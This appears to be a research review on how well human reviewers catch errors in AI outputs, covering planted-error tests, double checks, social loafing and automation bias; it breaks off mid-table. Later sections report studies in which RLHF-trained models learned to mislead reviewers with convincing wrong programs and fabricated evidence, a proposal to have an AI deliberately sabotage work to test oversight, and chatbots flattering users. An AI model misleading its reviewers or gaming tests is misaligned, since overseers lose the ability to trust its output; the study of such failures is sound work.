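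When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that the students shifted their attention towards shapes like the frequently planted letter and didn't inspect more items overall. If code reviewers behave the same way, a test made up mostly of security holes would make them better at finding security holes but not wrong calculations. The test would be useful training, but the team's score would exaggerate its general ability to find errors.

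### When there is no answer key

Planting an error requires knowing that it is an error, and even experts disagree about many AI outputs. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, with about six minutes per proposal. When one researcher scored one proposal above another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

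The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, agreement with researchers from the other pair rose to 68%, an improvement that came from 65 of 353 comparisons. Agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% after the discussion, so discussion alone didn't produce the improvement. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and estimated agreement on these at 77%.

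Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier research. An answer key could settle disagreements caused by mistakes like these. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. Baig and colleagues could record these differences but had no independent way to decide who was right.

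An unreliable answer key also limits how well anyone can score. Suppose each of the 92 comparisons has a right answer, and the experts and the key are equally reliable but make unrelated mistakes. Their 77% agreement would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time. A reviewer who was always right would score only about 87%, because the key would be wrong on the rest.

Leaving out disputed cases makes a test more reliable, but the test then measures only how well a team handles clear cases. That may be of little use if the team mostly decides questions such as whether a hiring system is unfair or a safety plan is adequate. For such work, an organisation may have to settle for measuring how consistently reviewers apply an agreed standard.

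### Measuring oversight in ordinary work

Organisations can also learn from errors that surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep records on random samples of AI-generated work, including code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before release or afterwards. The company could then compare defect rates at different levels of review.

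This uses real errors, but it can count only those that somebody finds. Suppose the programmers caught 12 of the 20 faults in their batch, and five of the other eight have since caused trouble. The company would calculate a catch rate of 12 out of 17, or 71%, when the true rate is 60%. A company that never looked for faults after release would appear to have a perfect review team. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that later checks won't find every defect, and might be better at finding human errors than AI ones. They also expect this to be one of the most laborious of their 14 proposed measures.

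Another of their proposals is closer to a planted-error test. The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert security holes in a copy of its working environment, then record what percentage of attempts its oversight caught. This would test the people and software together. However, an AI system that is following orders may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted, and the copy may be less realistic than the original.

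Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how a company could use reviewers' measured success rate to decide whether an AI agent is ready for use. In their main example, an agent answers questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. The company accepts answers that the agent gives with high confidence and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The share of cases that end up right is:

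(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Suppose the company accepts 70% of the answers without review, and 85% of those are right. If it wants 80% of all cases to end up right, reviewers must get at least 68% of the remaining cases right. Reviewers who got 28 of 40 test cases right scored 70%, which is above that requirement. But Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower end of the plausible range, which here is about 57%. At that rate, only 77% of all cases would end up right, so the company would need better reviewers or a larger test.

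This success rate counts the correct answers reviewers leave alone as well as the errors they catch, so it isn't the same as a catch rate. It also applies only to the kind of cases the company tested. The answers an agent is least sure of are often the hardest to check, so reviewers who do well on a random sample may do worse on the cases that reach them.

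## Do several checkers catch more errors than one?

Suppose each of the three programmers catches 70% of the faults in a batch when working alone. If two of them check the same changes, a fault gets through only if both miss it. Each misses 30%, so if their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and the pair catches 91%. All three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so together they catch 97.3%. In general, n checkers who each catch a share p of the faults together catch:

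1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In practice, people tend to miss the same things. If each checker misses a share q, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is:

q² + r × q(1 − q)

If each checker misses a fraction q of the faults, both would miss q² of them by chance. The share that both miss can exceed q² by at most q(1 − q), which happens when they miss exactly the same faults, and r is the fraction of that maximum excess that actually occurs. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of the faults. The pair therefore catches about 80%, and the second checker adds only half the benefit they would if the two missed faults independently.

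A correlation of 0.5 can arise without copying. Suppose that 60 of 100 faults are easy and each programmer catches 97% of them, while the other 40 are hard and each programmer catches 30%. Each programmer then catches about 70 faults. Two programmers working separately catch about 80 between them, and a third raises the total to only about 86. Nearly all the faults they miss are hard, so adding someone who knows something the others don't would help more than adding someone with the same knowledge.

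### How many people have to object?

Extra checkers also add false alarms. If each programmer objects to 10% of the sound changes, and these mistakes are unrelated too, at least one of the three will object to 27% of them. The team's results then depend on how many members have to object before it reports a change. For a batch of 200 changes with 20 faults, the expected numbers are:

| Rule | Faults caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) |
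|---|---|---|
| One programmer works alone | 14 | 18 |
| Any of the three objects | 19.5 | 49 |
| At least two of the three object | 15.7 | 5 |
| All three object | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Letting any member's objection count catches the most faults, but part of the improvement comes from flagging more changes. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, one programmer who lowered their threshold until they flagged 27% of the sound changes would catch 88% of the faults. So one programmer could achieve about two-thirds of the improvement from 70% to 97% alone.

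A majority vote does better than one programmer on both counts, but only because each programmer catches more than half of the faults. If each caught 40%, a majority would catch 35%, because programmers who noticed a fault would often be outvoted. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to find errors that most reviewers miss.

### Do people try less hard with a partner?

All these figures depend on people checking as carefully in a team as they do alone. But people may put less effort into a task when they do it with others, which is called social loafing. In classic experiments that Cymek describes, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were doing it too. Working with others can also increase effort, because people may compete with a partner or try to make up for a weak one.

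Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, used a mathematical model to work out when loafing cancels the benefit of an extra checker. In the model, each team member decides how carefully to check, weighing the effort against a punishment that everyone receives if an error gets through. With more colleagues, someone else is more likely to catch what a member misses, so everyone checks less carefully. Whether the team still catches more errors depends on how quickly checking gets harder as a person's miss rate falls.

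In Cheng's model, someone who would catch 70% of errors alone catches only 45% in a pair if each halving of their miss rate takes the same amount of extra effort. The pair then catches 70% together, the same as one person working alone. If each halving takes twice as much extra effort as the last, the two people catch 55% each and 80% together. If each halving takes less extra effort than the last, the pair catches fewer errors than one person would. The model leaves out pride, habit and concern for whoever the error would harm, so it shows only that adding people could reduce the number of errors caught.

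Political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar point about guarding nuclear sites. If every additional person makes each member about 15% less reliable, a team of two or three still does better than one person, but a larger team can do worse. For example, if each checker catches 70% of errors alone and that rate falls by 15 percentage points for each added colleague, two checkers together catch 80%, three catch 78% and four catch 68%.

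#### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether people relax when they share responsibility for monitoring. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses by clicking to see the raw data. Some believed they alone were responsible for the monitoring, and others believed they shared it with the person at the next workstation.

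People who thought they were working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for those who thought they had a partner. When the researchers combined the partners' results, they counted 125 diagnoses that at least one of the two had checked. That wasn't significantly more than 112, but the study had so few teams that it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

The loss seems to come from lower effort rather than from partners checking the same diagnoses. If two people each checked 85 of the 144 diagnoses at random, they would cover about 119 between them, slightly fewer than the pairs did. If they each checked 112, they would cover about 137. So loafing removed roughly half of the coverage a second person should have added. The gap also grew over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less. Because the automation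 never failed, the study measured how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures for participants to catch. Some people worked alone and others with a partner. Some partners were led to expect that only the team's performance would count, and others that they would each receive feedback on their own performance. Partners who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the partners found no more failures than one person did.

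Two partners can still catch more failures than one person working alone, even if each catches 25% fewer than they would alone. If a person alone caught 70% of failures, each partner would catch 52.5%, and together they would catch 77% if their misses were unrelated. The advantage disappears only if people alone catch about 89%, or if partners tend to miss the same failures.

People who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as those working alone, and their teams caught more failures than individuals did. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had similarly found in 2013 that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing (*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*). To give reviewers feedback on their misses, a company would need to plant errors or keep a good record of faults found later.

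### When one person checks after another

People who review AI outputs often work in sequence, with one checking what another has already approved. The second check is blinded if the second person can't see what the first one found, and nonblinded if they can.

Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and nonblinded second checks in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant where participants had other tasks to do at the same time. In Cymek's account, neither person loafed when the second check was blinded. When it was nonblinded and the first checker was very reliable, the second person did much less checking and didn't use the time saved to do better at the other tasks. In both arrangements, pairs still checked more products and found more defects than individuals.

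Cymek's two 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched 320 grainy pictures that imitated breast X-rays for the letter E, and had to ignore the letter F. Only one picture in ten contained an E, and people are more likely to miss rare targets. Each picture was blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved over it, so the computer could record how much of the picture they had examined and for how long. A coloured frame warned them if they took more than about nine seconds on a picture.

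Sixty people took part in the blinded experiment and 57 in the nonblinded one. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second checker in a pair.

| | Seconds per picture | Targets found (of 9) | False alarms in 320 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blinded experiment** | | | |
| Alone | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Pair combined | 15.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| **Nonblinded experiment** | | | |
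| Alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First checker | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second checker | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The blinded figures for targets are averages over four blocks of 80 pictures, each with nine targets. The nonblinded figures come from the last block only, because until then the second checkers saw marks on every target.

In the blinded experiment, people worked as hard in a pair as alone. First checkers found 50% of the targets and second checkers 46%. Pairs found 71%, compared with the 73% expected if their misses were unrelated. This result is much closer to what unrelated misses would produce than to the example with a correlation of 0.5, probably because all the targets were the same letter and several participants found each one, so misses came mostly from inattention or bad luck. However, two non-specialists will both miss a security hole that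 only a specialist would recognise.

In the nonblinded experiment, second checkers spent significantly less time on each picture than first checkers. This isn't clear evidence of loafing, because they didn't spend significantly less time than people working alone. Part of the gap arose because first checkers took longer than people working alone, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). First checkers may have slowed down because they knew somebody would see their work. Second checkers also raised far fewer false alarms, perhaps because they became more reluctant to mark anything their partner had passed.

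Pairs still found more targets than one person did in both experiments, because two people together spent about twice as long on the pictures and each missed more than half of the targets, leaving them for the other to find. First checkers were also more careful, which made up for second checkers being any less careful.

The nonblinded result is weaker evidence about real handovers than it seems, because second checkers saw marks that the researchers had prepared, not their partner's own findings. The marks were correct for three blocks and absent in the fourth, so the partner appeared very reliable until then. But the pair's score combined these second checkers' results with those of first checkers who found fewer than half of the targets. A real second checker would soon have noticed how much such a partner missed, and might have worked harder.

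#### When the first checker is a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first checker with a robot arm. Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in pictures of 320 circuit boards. Half of them believed they were double-checking the robot's work and saw its marks, which the researchers had prepared. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the other five were all in the last quarter of the boards, after the robot had seemed perfect for a long time.

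People who worked with the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, and people who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on the boards, uncovered about the same area, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager can't confirm that a second check is careful by recording how long it takes or which files the reviewer opens.

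The evidence is modest, because there were only five defects per person and the difference would not be significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The robot and a person together also still caught far more defects than a person alone, 98% compared with about 80%. But if people working with the robot had stayed as alert as those working alone, about 0.8 defects per 320 boards would have got past both, instead of 1.7.

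### Why the results differ

The pairs in Cymek's 2024 experiments clearly outperformed individuals, but most earlier studies found no such advantage. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, in aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None of them found that two people detected errors better than one, though some may have missed a real difference because they were small.

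Differences between the tasks probably matter too. In the chemical plant, a participant who stopped monitoring could turn to other work, while a participant searching pictures had nothing else to do. People who monitor a system together also have to react within seconds, and each can hope that the other is watching. People who check in sequence each have a set amount of work to finish.

The studies also differ in how much one person leaves for the next to find. People working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses in the 2016 plant study but found about 40% of the letters in the 2024 study. If two people's misses were unrelated and neither loafed, a second person would add 17 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second, so the advantage is larger and easier to detect when individuals do badly.

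The first checker's reliability also affects how hard the second one works. Cymek describes an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker was highly reliable, but not if the first checker was less reliable. In another study, people searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks after a first inspector had found only 66% of them, which they could all see. Telling some of them that the first inspector was very experienced made no difference to how many cracks they found. Seeing a partner's mistakes seems to affect checkers more than the partner's reputation does. An AI agent that rarely makes mistakes could therefore lead people to check its work less carefully and miss the few mistakes it does make.

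#### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, and the evidence there is mixed as well. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies. Three were of high quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors with a double check. Staff didn't always follow the procedure, so some of these studies may have measured the effect of requiring double checks rather than doing them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a completed form doesn't prove that two nurses checked independently. Interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse all make double checking harder.

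ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation by Douglass and others (2018) that gave much better results. A single check caught 9% of dosing errors, and a double check caught 33%. A single check caught 54% of wrong vials, and a double check caught 100%. If the two people's checks were independent and equally good, we would expect a double check to catch 17% of dosing errors and 79% of wrong vials. The extra improvement could be due to chance, or having a second person may have made both people more careful.

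In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read the same images. Cymek reports that some studies of this practice found a small increase in detected cancers, while others found no increase, or one outweighed by false alarms. One Dutch study found that blinded second readings detected slightly more cancers than nonblinded ones but also produced slightly more false alarms.

#### A law that relies on two people

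The EU AI Act's two-person rule for remote identification, which applies from December 2, 2027, is based on the assumption that a second checker will catch errors the first one misses. If each person rejects 70% of false matches, both will accept 9% of them when their mistakes are independent and 19.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

The two checkers' errors are probably substantially correlated, because both people start from the same system's suggestion. If the system confuses a suspect with somebody who looks very similar, the resemblance that fools one person may well fool the other. The experiments also suggest that it matters whether the second person knows what the first decided and whether either will ever learn that they were wrong, and two signatures on a match don't establish any of this.

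### Should checkers discuss what they find?

Discussion could help if one person has noticed something the other hasn't, but it also makes people's judgements less independent. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains for 32 minutes. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

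Even expecting a discussion may make people less accurate. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, people searched pictures in pairs and gave one answer before exchanging limited information and another afterwards. Their first answers were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 19% and 23% in two similar experiments where people worked alone. The exchange can't have misled them because it hadn't happened yet. Perhaps they took less care because they knew they would have a second chance, or the other person's presence distracted them.

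#### Sharing confidence

Discussion works better when two people disagree about something they have both examined. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained the patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. Among 15 pairs whose members were about equally good at the task, the joint answers were better than the better member's own.

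The results fit a model in which people tell each other how confident they are, and the pair goes with whoever is more confident. If their individual sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the best sensitivity the pair can reach in this way is:

(s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people therefore become about 41% more sensitive together. But if one person's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the other's, the pair does worse than its better member alone. Sensitivity here plays the same role as d′. If Anna has a d′ of 1.8 and Ben 1.4, they can reach about 2.3 together. If Ben's is only 0.6, they reach 1.7, and Anna would do better alone. This happens because Ben's confidence counts as much as Anna's, although hers is based on better evidence.

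To test this, Bahrami and colleagues secretly made the displays harder for one partner to see. The pairs' advantage disappeared, and most pairs with very unequal sensitivities did worse than the better partner alone. In another experiment, partners could see each other's choices but couldn't talk, and they too did no better than the better partner. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still improved. This is encouraging for oversight teams, who rarely find out whether they were right.

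Every trial had one correct display and both partners saw the same pictures, so the task was to settle a disagreement, not to search a large body of work for an unknown number of errors. Confidence may also become less informative as people work together. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes earlier findings that partners' confidence ratings tend to converge over time. If Anna and Ben always sound equally sure, you can't tell from their confidence which of them is more likely to be right.

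#### Combining answers without discussion

An organisation can also combine people's judgements without having them confer. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes work by Kurvers and others (2016), who applied two simple rules to diagnoses that doctors had made independently. One rule picks the most confident doctor's diagnosis, and the other picks the majority's. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than the best doctor's when the doctors were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed widely.

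Arithmetic explains the pattern for majority votes. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the hospital would do better to rely on the best doctor alone. The researchers therefore recommend considering doctors' accuracy when forming groups. To do this, a manager needs a record of each person's accuracy, which a planted-error test could supply.

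In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined lists of possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students had drawn up independently for online cases. Combined lists from as few as two people were more accurate than individual ones, and accuracy kept rising as groups grew to nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Combining several people's knowledge can therefore make up for a lack of expertise, at least when each person has a reasonable chance of listing the right answer.

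#### When nobody has the whole picture

Voting fails, even when votes are weighted by confidence, if each person has only part of the evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece that points to innocence. Each person sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three vote guilty. Together they know three reasons to acquit and two to convict, but they will discover this only by talking.

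Psychologists call this a hidden profile. It could easily occur in a code review. One programmer knows that a function now accepts text from the public, and another knows that the database runs whatever text the function passes on. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but together they create a serious security hole. Asking both programmers for their verdicts wouldn't reveal it, however confident they were.

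Groups are bad at solving hidden profiles, which are problems where members must pool what each of them knows to find the best answer. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis of 65 studies by Lu and others, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when every member had all of it. Larger groups talked for longer but didn't necessarily share more of the information that only one member had.

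The usual explanation is that people mostly discuss what they all already know. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members come from different fields. They may focus on an applicant's track record, which everybody can judge, and neglect a point that only one expert understands. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that people are more likely to mention and repeat shared arguments than arguments only one person knows.

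Mojzisch and Schulz‐Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, give a different cause. They found that the main problem in discussions was that groups exchanged too little information overall, rather than favouring information that every member already had. Even groups whose discussions had no apparent problems didn't always find the best answer, so members must sometimes have heard the relevant facts without changing their minds. If this is right, longer and more thorough discussion would help but wouldn't be enough.

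#### Reading alone, then meeting

Software inspection often combines the two approaches, with reviewers reading the code separately and then meeting to discuss their findings. In the meeting, they can connect facts that are harmless on their own, like the two that make up the security hole. They can also remove false alarms and correct simple misreadings like those the safety researchers in the TASTE study found when they discussed their disagreements.

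A meeting can also remove real findings. If the three programmers each catch 70% of the 20 faults and their misses are unrelated, nearly four faults will be on only one person's list. A team that drops whatever the majority doubts will lose all of these, and its catch rate will fall from 97% to 78%. Without a meeting, the company keeps every real finding, but somebody has to investigate 49 false alarms.

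A company could check whether its review meetings are worthwhile by collecting each reviewer's list of errors beforehand and comparing the lists with the final report. If it had planted errors in the batch, it could count how many the team found only during the meeting and how many a reviewer had listed beforehand but the team decided not to report.

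## How well do people catch errors made by AI systems?

People who check AI outputs miss many of the errors. In most experiments where the researchers knew which outputs were wrong, reviewers caught between 20% and 70% of the errors. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they check what AI tells them, for example against other online sources. But surveys can't measure how many errors people catch, because a person can check an answer and still believe it when it is wrong.

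### Measured catch rates

Three sets of experiments cover medical advice, text and code. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors with CORA, an AI system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge programs and answers to questions about a long text, which AI models had written before and after training that rewarded output for winning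 approval.

| Source | Reviewers | Material | AI errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors | Questions about skin diseases | 34% | 10% |
| Dratsch and others, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 18% to 20% |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 programming students | Short programs | 70% before the training, 52% after | Not given separately |
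| Wen and colleagues | 35 experienced readers | Answers about a long text | 53% to 59% before, 30% to 35% after | Not given separately |

In the two medical rows, an error counts as caught only if the person ended up with the right answer. If a doctor noticed a problem with CORA's wrong answer but replaced it with a different wrong answer, the error counts as missed, so these figures may understate how often people suspected the AI was wrong.

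Based on the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and doctors ended up right in 31 of those 92. In 48 of the 92 cases, the doctor had the right answer before seeing CORA's, but in 17 of these the doctor switched to CORA's answer. In the other 44, the doctor had also been wrong at first and never found the right answer. Most of the 61 misses therefore happened because the doctor didn't know the answer, and telling people to trust AI less would help only with the 17 in which a doctor who knew it deferred to CORA.

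Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90% for the doctors with unaltered recommendations.

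The 76% includes three cases with no planted error. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group did, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did so. The 62% is therefore not quite a catch rate, because some doctors may have answered correctly without ever seeing the bad advice.

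There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents on three X-ray experiments. The person caught 12% of the sub-agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These rates are hard to compare with the others. Nobody planted the errors, so the total probably leaves out any that everyone missed. The agents also corrected many errors themselves, perhaps before the person could catch them. The person helped most with errors that took scientific judgement to recognise or showed up in a chart. The person also introduced some errors, once telling the agents that they had collected no data when the files were already on disk.

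#### Reassuring percentages

Some studies report much smaller numbers, usually because they use a different denominator. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2% of all readings. That total includes readings where the AI was right. The pathologists would have adopted one in 50 of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 10% of readings, but one in five if it was wrong in 1%.

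*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29 assessments, so it did slightly more harm than good on this question.

### Why AI errors are hard to spot

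Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when there is evidence against it. The experiment with 27 radiologists shows how strong it can be. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

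That experiment exaggerates the problem in one way, because few hospitals would use a system that is wrong 30% of the time. But rarer errors might be even harder to catch, as rare targets are in visual searches. Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

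Time pressure seems to affect how bad the mistakes are more than how often people make them. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time whether or not they were in a hurry, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were hurried.

Automation can also cause people to lose the knowledge they need to check its work. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an automated industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. If the three programmers stopped writing code, they might gradually lose the ability to recognise subtle faults in it.

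#### Fluent answers and helpful citations

People often show signs of doubt when they give a wrong answer, such as hesitation or a clumsy explanation, but an AI system can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. This plausibly makes people more trusting, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study in its field that had tested this directly. The radiologists saw only a category on a scale, so automation bias doesn't depend on fluent language.

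The evidence about citations is better. In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. When doctors thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in only eight of 23 cases (35%). When they thought no source supported it, they kept their own in 23 of 25 (92%).

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random. Questions on which a source seems to support the wrong answer may simply be harder, and a doctor who already has doubts may read the source more generously. It is also reasonable for doctors to be swayed by citations, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated an answer thought a source supported it, and 66% when they didn't. But when a source seems to support a wrong answer, the citation doesn't help doctors notice the error.

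Faults in AI-written code can be just as hard to notice. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, were among the most common. A program with such a bug may run without error messages and look normal unless the reviewer works out what it should have done.

### Training that rewards looking right

Some AI errors may be hard to spot because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the model until the second program scores it highly. If raters miss an error, the model gets the same reward as for a correct answer, so RLHF rewards the model for convincing people as well as for being right.

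Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This was a reasonable substitute because the human reviewers also relied mostly on a few simple tests. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training, and earned more for correct judgements.

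The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their output more often. In programming, reviewers accepted 30% of wrong programs before the training and 48% after it, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten reviewers did worse on the later programs, but with so few reviewers the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

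Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers who couldn't follow the code depended even more on their tests. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

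When the researchers instead rewarded a model for correctness, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in current models, which are far larger than those in the study and whose developers may use better rewards.

Later research supports parts of this account without repeating the experiment. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that chatbots side with their users more often than people judging the same situations, and that users prefer and trust the models that do this most. If developers train on those preferences, they will reward agreement. The CORA experiment shows how an apparently supportive source can persuade even an expert to abandon the right answer. None of this shows that training has made a current model's errors harder to catch. To establish that, researchers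 would have to give reviewers wrong outputs from the same model before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Does checking improve the result?

Catching some errors isn't enough to make the final result more accurate, because reviewers also reject correct outputs. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. Reviewers put right a share h of its errors, and replace a share f of its correct answers with wrong ones. The change in accuracy, compared with using the AI alone, is:

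e × h − (1 − e) × f

CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. Doctors corrected 34% of its errors, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but they also overrode 10% of its correct answers, which lowered it by about 9 points. The doctors were right in 83% of decisions with CORA and 71% without it, but CORA alone would have been right in 87.5%. At these rates of correcting errors and overriding correct answers, the doctors' checks would have improved on CORA only if it had been wrong in more than about 24% of decisions.

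An older experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that people overrode 35% of an AI's wrong recommendations and 18% of its correct ones. Because the AI was wrong only about a third of the time, these overrides corrected about as many errors as they introduced. The final decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI alone.

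This arithmetic applies when a reviewer's decision is final. If the programmers reject a sound change, somebody investigates and the company loses an hour, but the rejection adds no error to the code. Letting reviewers ask for a second look, instead of making them choose between their own answer and the AI's, removes much of the harm of a false alarm.

#### What 106 experiments found

The doctors' result is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

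Human-AI combinations did worse on tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be. Approving or rejecting an AI output is a choice between fixed options, so oversight is the kind of task on which combinations did badly.

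It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
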